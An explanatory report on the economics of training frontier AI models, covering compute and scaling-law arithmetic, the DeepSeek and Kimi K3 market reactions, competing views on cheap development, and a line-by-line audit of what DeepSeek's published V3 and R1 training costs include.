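# Whether frontier-level AI can be built cheaply: the evidence on data, compute and cost

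## How compute, data and money turn into a trained model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the data, skilled labour and computing needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Some developers report far smaller sums. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that training its V3 model cost a few million dollars. People have argued ever since about whether such figures mean frontier-level AI can be built cheaply, and much of the argument is about which expenses a "training cost" includes.

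### From text to a working model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called *tokens*, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. The function's adjustable numbers are called *parameters*, or weights, and a current model has billions of them, sometimes more than a trillion.

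*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which continues text well and has learned a lot but makes a poor assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once) or similar chips.

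*Post-training* covers the steps after pretraining that shape the base model's behaviour and skills. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good answers. They also reward it for answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, for correct answers. Post-training used to add only modestly to the cost, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. A cost figure for pretraining alone therefore leaves out more than it used to.

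*Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers. The model generates one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the parameters. Reasoning models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, so an answer can take many times as much computation as a direct reply.

### Counting the arithmetic

*Compute* means the number of arithmetic operations spent on a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The standard estimate for training is

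**C = 6 × N × D**

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, explains the 6. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, which makes 4 more. Text that the model sees twice counts twice. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passage, so it runs low for very long texts.

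N has to be the number of *active* parameters because many current models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. In a *dense* model, every parameter works on every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a large set of parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of how such models scale, counts all the weights in the model as total parameters, and only the non-expert parts plus the experts that the router selects as active parameters.

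A model can have far more total parameters than active ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimated pretraining compute is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameters instead would give an answer 33 times too high.

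The saving is only in arithmetic. The hardware still has to hold every expert in memory, and the developer has to keep the load balanced so that no expert goes unused (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Counting the dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert compute into money like this:

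**dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The peak is the chip's rated top speed. *Utilization* is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10²² FLOP. A chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 35% utilization, performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 48,000 GPU-hours, or two days on a thousand chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $96,000.

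An estimate like that is rough. For pretraining, Denain and Wu allow for utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the same hypothetical run costs between $72,000 and $337,000. The cost of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, is even harder to estimate because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

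With the chip, utilization and price from the invented case, pretraining V4-Pro would take about 7.8 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million. This is a rough calculation, not DeepSeek's own figure. One reason it is far below "hundreds of millions" is that it covers only pretraining. The *final training run* includes both the pretraining and the post-training that produce the released model. *R&D compute* is all the compute used to develop models: experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write), failed and unreleased runs, and final training runs. The equation works for any of these if someone knows the FLOP. Outsiders almost never know the FLOP for R&D compute, so Denain and Wu took two companies' spending from their stock-market filings instead.

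### What more compute buys

Pretraining has an unusually predictable return. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results of several hundred training runs with a formula of this kind, known as a scaling law:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- L is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Technically it is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.
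- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model. A sets its size and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the same kind of penalty for having finite data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the original data and corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These values come from one family of dense models and its data, so the losses below are useful for showing the shape of the curve, not for predicting the loss of a 2026 model. The table applies the formula to four models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and prices them at the invented case's rates.

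| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $190 | 2.530 | 0.713 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | $19,000 | 2.131 | 0.314 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | 1.955 | 0.138 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $190 million | 1.878 | 0.061 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40, the next by 0.18, and the last by 0.08. Equal reductions in loss also require increasingly large multiples of compute. Going from a loss of 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times the compute, from 2.1 to 2.0 about 12 times, and from 2.0 to 1.9 about 85 times. The last multiplier is uncertain because it depends on how close 1.9 is to E. Moving E up or down by its standard error of 0.03, with the other constants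 fixed, gives anything from 35 to 390, but the multipliers still rise with each step.

The history of how developers divide their compute suggests that lowering loss by a few hundredths can be worth millions of dollars. A fixed compute budget fixes 6ND, so a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022 developers usually chose a very large model. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded in 2020 that ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is the *compute-optimal* allocation. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained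 on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, although the corrected formula puts their losses less than 0.03 apart. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has also held up better than the constants first published with it. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter; their own fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla study, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count was used.

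Developers now depart from the rule on purpose, because it gives the lowest loss for a training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which van Duijn and colleagues calculate as nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The invented model illustrates the trade-off. At 100 tokens per parameter, its predicted loss is 2.063. Splitting the same 6 × 10²² FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of about 22 billion parameters with a predicted loss of 2.053. That split could also have matched the smaller model's loss with about a fifth less training compute, but the smaller model needs less than half as much compute as the 22-billion-parameter model for every token it produces. Over-training also requires far more text, which is in limited supply. It is unclear how to apply the rule to mixture-of-experts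 models. For example, V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter.

### Getting the same result with less

The scaling law applies to a fixed method, but methods improve. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute.

The *compute-equivalent gain* of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) writes it as C′/C, where C is the training compute of the improved model and C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to match it. If the gain is 5, a model without the improvement needs five times as much training compute to perform as well.

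Using that single number assumes that the factor is the same for small and huge runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If a new design halves the compute for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP but cuts it twentyfold at 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is *scale-dependent*, and a developer with a small budget gets little of it.

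*Distillation* is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The teacher may be a competitor's model or the developer's own. DeepSeek, for example, trained specialist models for V4 and distilled them into one. Because the teacher has to exist already, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes.

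### Three meanings of "cheap"

People who call a model cheap may be referring to the cost of reaching a new level of capability first, the cost of matching that level later, or the cost of using the model.

The first developer to reach a new level of capability pays for R&D compute, including failed experiments. Training a frontier model also keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cost has grown more slowly than compute mostly because chips have improved, with the performance per dollar of AI chips rising about 49% a year since 2023.

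A later developer can spend less for several reasons. If rental prices fall in step with gains in chip performance per dollar, two years at that rate would cut the cost of the hypothetical $96,000 run to about $43,000, before counting any algorithmic progress. The later developer can also skip much of the search. Denain and Wu list some of the ways: using publications and rumours, training on data from frontier models, studying how those models behave, or just knowing that the result is possible. A latecomer's low cost is therefore weak evidence about what the first developer had to spend or could have saved.

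Running a trained model (inference) needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 20 billion for the invented model. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so inference has taken as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed 3 trillion tokens for its users. A developer can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, as Meta did with the small Llama 3, and can also change the model's design. With a million tokens of text in its context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token that its predecessor V3.2 did, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, despite having more active parameters.

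The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Davidson and colleagues describe a method in which one model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. This improved results as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. It required almost no extra training but made each answer about 200 times more expensive.

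## Three positions on whether capable AI can be built cheaply

People who say that capable AI is becoming cheap to build may be making either of two claims. The *weak claim* is that once one developer has reached a level of capability, the cost of reaching it again, or of using it, falls quickly. The *strong claim* is that a developer can match today's best models with minimal data and compute.

Almost nobody disputes the weak claim. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data reduce the cost of developing models about threefold each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. People disagree about the strong claim, though much of the evidence they cite supports only the weak one.

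### The market shocks of January 2025 and July 2026

The public argument took off in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek put R1's cost at under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on its comparable model, o1 (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*). On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell nearly 17%, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Nvidia lost more than $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), the largest one-day loss by any company in US history (Nusca, 2025, Fortune).

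The second shock came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking platform Arena, thought it might be the biggest release of the year. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The next day, the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*.

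Nvidia closed only 2.21% lower that day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market*, 2026), and chip stocks had already been sliding for weeks. The main chip index lost 21% over July. *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) attributes this decline to doubts about big technology companies' spending plans and profit-taking, as well as cheap open models. Z.ai, a Chinese company that also sells low-priced models, fell almost 30%, one of the day's worst falls. Investors were evidently reacting to a new competitor as well as to the idea of cheap AI.

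Share prices are poor evidence about training costs. The fall in Nvidia's shares makes sense if cheap models reduce demand for chips, but cheap models could also increase it. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, cites an analysis by Citadel Securities in which usage and total spending on AI rose as prices per token fell. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

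### "Cheap development is real"

Those who think capable AI can be built cheaply start with the shortages Chinese developers face. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, so Chinese developers had to get more out of the hardware they had. The analyst Grace Shao says they are so short of compute, capital and talent that many are careful with all three. In *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026), Gordon reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said this would have been inconceivable when the controls began. Another consultant, George Chen, points out that one Nvidia chip costs as much as ten from Huawei or other Chinese makers, though this price comparison doesn't measure how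 much work the ten can do.

Optimists also argue that knowledge spreads between developers. Most Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, so the next developer doesn't have to start from scratch. For example, the American startup behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The broadest evidence on their side comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. Jernite and Luccioni (2026), in *AI's Never Just One Thing*, estimated training costs across many types of AI system. They argue that people have come to see a few very expensive chatbots as representative of all AI, partly because the companies that own most of the computing power benefit from that impression.

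| Type of system | Lower-cost example | Higher-cost example |
|---|---|---|
| Small language models | SmolLM2: $250,000 | Qwen3 8B: $4.5 million |
| Mid-range language models, up to 32 billion parameters | Nemotron Nano: $1.3 million | Qwen3-32B: $16 million |
| Large open-weight models | Qwen3 Next: $1.5–2 million | Kimi K2.5: up to $35 million |
| Large closed models | Grok 3: $218 million | GPT-4.5: $334 million |

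Older models for single tasks, such as Whisper for speech recognition, are the least expensive. They would cost at most a few thousand dollars to train today, and many are still widely used. A mid-range language model, at $1 million to $20 million, is within the research budget of hundreds or even thousands of companies. Some inexpensive systems also perform very well. Jernite and Luccioni cite a translation model from Tencent, small enough for a phone, that beats the previous best, and OpenFold3, an open model for predicting protein structures that scores within a standard deviation of Google's AlphaFold3.

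Adapting an existing model is cheaper still. VibeThinker, a small model for coding and similar tasks, began as a general model that cost about $410,000 to train. Further training on mathematics added $25,000, and the last developer in the chain, the social media company Weibo, spent $7,800, less than 2% of the total. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026), a companion article, compares the largest models to Formula 1 cars, which are impressive but unnecessary for everyday errands.

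Jernite and Luccioni deliberately err on the high side in their cost estimates for open models. For an adapted model, they include the cost of training its base, and where a developer disclosed too little, they scale up the known cost of a similar model in proportion to the training data. But they count only the compute for the main training run. They reason that this run accounts for at least half of compute spending wherever developers report the rest. Those developers are mostly academics, non-profits and startups. Denain and Wu found that the main run made up less than half of compute spending in the accounts of two companies that train much larger models.

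Jernite and Luccioni say it is unclear what causes the six- to tenfold gap between Kimi K2.5 and the two closed models, but they suggest that closed developers spend heavily on learning from their users' data. Release dates may explain part of the gap. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out about a year before Kimi K2.5, and at Epoch AI's rate, a year would account for a factor of three.

Overall, the study makes a good case that most useful AI did not need a frontier budget. It gives much weaker support to the strong claim, that frontier-level AI can be built cheaply. As Jernite and Luccioni acknowledge, the small models that rival the most expensive systems do so only on particular tasks. The open models that come closest to those systems overall are also the most expensive in their class.

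### "The low figures are an illusion"

Sceptics replied within hours of the January 2025 crash. Gavin Baker, an investor, pointed out that DeepSeek's paper excluded the cost of earlier research and of *ablation* experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. According to McKenna, Baker concluded that a $6 million run can produce a model like R1 only if the developer has already spent hundreds of millions on research and has access to much larger clusters of chips. Baker also doubted that DeepSeek could have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. Baker accepted that R1 was good and that using it cost 93% less than using o1, but objected to the price given for building it.

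Others doubted DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which export controls barred it from buying. Wang called this his "understanding" and gave no proof, though Elon Musk agreed, replying "Obviously". Wang, too, did not dispute the model's abilities, which were comparable to those of the best American models in Scale AI's tests.

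Kimi K3 drew the same two accusations. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and had distilled American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot had not disclosed its hardware. In February 2026, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Beijing calls such accusations "groundless". The analyst Patrick Moorhead considered the response to K3 an "overreaction", much like the response to DeepSeek.

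Low prices are also misleading. At its launch K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, but neither figure is a training cost. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of an AI measurement company, told Gordon that anyone running a downloaded model pays only for "GPUs and energy", while Anthropic's price also has to cover its research. Chinese developers also accept thinner profits to win customers. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* repeats reports that K3 uses so many more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that its price advantage disappears.

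These complaints rest on a general argument that scale produces abilities that low-budget methods cannot. Its usual source is an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes it by using far more computation for search or learning. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

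Sutton's essay only partly supports the view that small developers' clever savings are one more shortcut that larger computers will make irrelevant. Sutton expects general methods to win because computation keeps getting cheaper, and it gets cheaper for small developers too. The methods that lose in his examples contain human knowledge of a particular field, whereas the mixture-of-experts design is a general method that makes computation go further. Sutton also doesn't compare two developers who use the same methods on different budgets, the comparison that matters for the strong claim.

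Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview published as *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that people had used Sutton's essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton answered that the models do use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

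Some people inside the leading companies have gone further than Sutton. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a post on the blog mtslive, quotes a leaked Anthropic fundraising document predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The blogger thought much the same when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, but admitted after K3 that the lead had not lasted as long as expected.

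### "Following is cheap, leading is expensive"

Anthropic complained that competitors use distillation to acquire capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. If so, followers do save money, which counts against the view that cheap development is an illusion, but the first developer of a capability can't save money this way.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set out this view in an essay in January 2025. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money, though "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested". His arithmetic, reproduced by Data Center Dynamics, starts from a historical fall in costs of about fourfold a year. A model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by then. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3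 to be worse than those models by the equivalent of another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend". He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, roughly what DeepSeek reported.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, and the factor of two is his personal judgement. Still, the calculation shows that DeepSeek's figure could be accurate without being remarkable.

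*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the theory behind this. When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the *access effect*), and every developer can get more performance from the same budget (the *performance effect*). As efficiency improves, a large developer reaches a given capability first. Further improvement brings that capability within a medium-sized developer's budget, but by then the large developer has a more capable model.

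A rough calculation suggests that falling costs alone can't explain how a developer could match the leader on a much smaller budget. If models get three times cheaper to develop each year, a developer who trains four months after the leader still needs about 70% of the leader's budget to match it. Matching it on a tenth of the budget should take about two years. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Not all open-weight developers have small budgets. But if some do spend a tenth as much as the leaders, then they have better methods, they are benefiting from the leaders' work, or the tests overstate how capable their models are.

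Epoch AI argues that a developer with little compute has a chance of overtaking its richer rivals only if it develops better algorithms and data than theirs. Copying their innovations or distilling their models mainly helps it catch up.

This view accepts the optimists' claims that efficiency gains are real and low-cost models are worth having, and the sceptics' claims that published costs are incomplete and followers rely on leaders. It also predicts that cheap models will keep matching what expensive ones have already shown to be possible, some months later, and that this delay will neither vanish nor grow without limit. If the leaders stopped advancing or hid their work better, followers should slow down or start spending more.

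Events so far have mostly fitted this view. Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts claims that the gap with the frontier has never been smaller. But Epoch AI's measurements show that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, June 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that even K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread to other developers.

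Even if the delay stays the same, it can matter less over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Once a cheap model is good enough for a job, the customer may not care that a better one exists. A Vox article, *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), explains what this means for investors, who had counted on the enormous cost of frontier models to keep competitors out. If it stays cheap to follow the leaders, they may have to keep paying for each advance and have only a few months to earn the money back.

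### What evidence could settle

Much of this disagreement comes down to things that people can measure, at least in principle:

- What share of a developer's total spending does its published training cost cover? Sceptics need the share to be small. They also need the missing part to be money that a newcomer would have to spend again.
- How fast does the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fall, and does a developer with a small budget get the same gain as one with a large budget? If the gains come mostly at large scale, scarcity is a weaker teacher than optimists suppose.
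- With methods and data held equal, how much worse does a model get when its developer cuts the training compute tenfold, and on which tasks?
- How little text can a model learn from and still be capable across many subjects, if none of that text comes from a stronger model?
- How much does a low-cost model lose when its developer does without the outputs of stronger models altogether? A small loss would favour the optimists, and a large one would mean that somebody else paid for much of the result.
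- How many months behind the frontier are developers that really do spend less, on tests they could not prepare for? The strong claim needs that number to approach zero while their budgets stay small. A single clear case of a low-spending developer reaching an important new capability first would count heavily against the view that leading has to be expensive.

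## What published training costs include and leave out

DeepSeek published the cost figure behind the 2025 argument in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours the chips spent on each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with US export rules. The H800 has the same peak speed but slower connections between chips.

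| Stage | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $5.576 million is what the run would have cost at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, not a bill that anyone paid. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu allow for, the figure would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

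### Checking the V3 figure

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, which multiplies 6 by the model's 37 billion active parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that averages 343 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 35% of the H800's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format (FP8). Utilization was about 23% of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use, which is 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Both percentages are plausible for a well-run training job.

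If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of those hours, each chip would have had to run at more than twice its 8-bit peak, which is impossible. But a developer that halved both the tokens and the hours in its report would pass the same check. Outsiders can confirm DeepSeek's parameter count because the company released the weights, but they must rely on the company for the token count.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) ran a similar check with its own scaling formulas and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower price per GPU-hour. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's design is consistent with the known scaling laws.

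Other developers' runs look similar. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects their published figures, and applying the same formula to those figures gives the speeds below. All three kinds of chip have the same peak 16-bit speed.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million (H800) | 35% |
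| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million (H200) | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 1.38 million (H100) | 24% |

DeepSeek got more computation out of each chip than the other developers did, possibly because it used 8-bit arithmetic. These comparisons are rough because the developers may not have counted the same training stages in their chip-hours.

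The most telling entry in the guide may be gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Training it took 2.1 million H100 hours, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. That is less than the figure for V3, yet nobody takes it as evidence that OpenAI has a low budget. A developer can spend a few million dollars on the final training run and almost any amount on the work around it.

The V3 figure is plausible for what it counts. Those who call it a fabrication would need evidence that DeepSeek misreported its tokens or hours. A better objection is that people have cited it as the full cost of developing the model, which it doesn't measure.

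### What DeepSeek said it left out

Directly after giving the total training cost, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure covers only the official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Gavin Baker was therefore right to object in January 2025 that the figure left out this work, but DeepSeek had published the same caveat a month earlier.

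The technical report also describes some of the work not included in the $5.576 million. DeepSeek had already tested V3's attention mechanism and its mixture-of-experts design in an earlier model, V2. It compared 8-bit with 16-bit training and trained 16-billion-parameter models to study ways of spreading work among the experts. Patel and colleagues say that the attention mechanism alone, which greatly reduces the memory needed to run the model, took a team several months to develop.

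V3's training also went unusually smoothly. DeepSeek reports no irrecoverable jumps in the loss and says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that had to start over halfway through would spend more on the same model, and its published cost might not include the failed attempt.

The $10,000 for post-training is the oddest entry. During that stage DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the V3 total leaves out the cost of training that teacher. It also seems unlikely that the entry's 5,000 GPU-hours would cover the usual trial and error. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example of such testing. To choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, the Olmo team tried four values, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000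 GPU-hours for one setting in one stage, about seven times V3's entire post-training entry. The two teams used different recipes, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek left anything out, but 5,000 GPU-hours looks like the compute for only the last successful pass.

The Olmo team declined to give a single dollar figure for its model and reported elapsed time instead. The team cautioned that even this time mostly reflects applying its best recipe and leaves out research ideas that would have made the project much longer. An unstable cluster also delayed post-training by several days. *Buy versus Build an LLM* estimates that Olmo 3.1 cost about $2.75 million by multiplying GPU-hours by a market price, which leaves out the delay and the research.

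Published training costs also leave out salaries. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees and repeat an allegation that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. One such salary would equal nearly a quarter of V3's published cost.

### R1's $294,000

The $6 million figure was for V3, though in January 2025 many people attributed it to R1, the reasoning model that had alarmed investors. DeepSeek's first estimate for R1 came later that year, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, as CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The estimate is in a table in the supplementary material of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), again based on an assumed $2 per H800-hour.

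| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, without first showing it worked examples. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read. DeepSeek then had it solve thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable solutions, had V3 tidy them up, and used them to start training R1. R1-Zero's training is therefore part of the cost of R1, and DeepSeek included it.

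The GPU-hours in the table match the chip count and running times the paper reports. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, or roughly 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours. This check is weaker than the one for V3 because it only compares the table with DeepSeek's own account of how long the chips ran. The cost equation is little help without the number of tokens the model generated during reinforcement learning.

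The biggest omission from R1's $294,000 training cost is V3, the model that DeepSeek started from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the additional cost of that base model at roughly $6 million. Adding V3's pretraining and long-text training to R1's own stages gives a total of about $5.9 million, of which R1's stages are 5%. Developers can avoid paying the other 95% if they start from V3, which is free to download, but not if they start without a model.

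DeepSeek also mentions trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which gave it the confidence to try the full-sized model. The table doesn't include the cost of those trials or the pay of the people who rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the rewritten examples.

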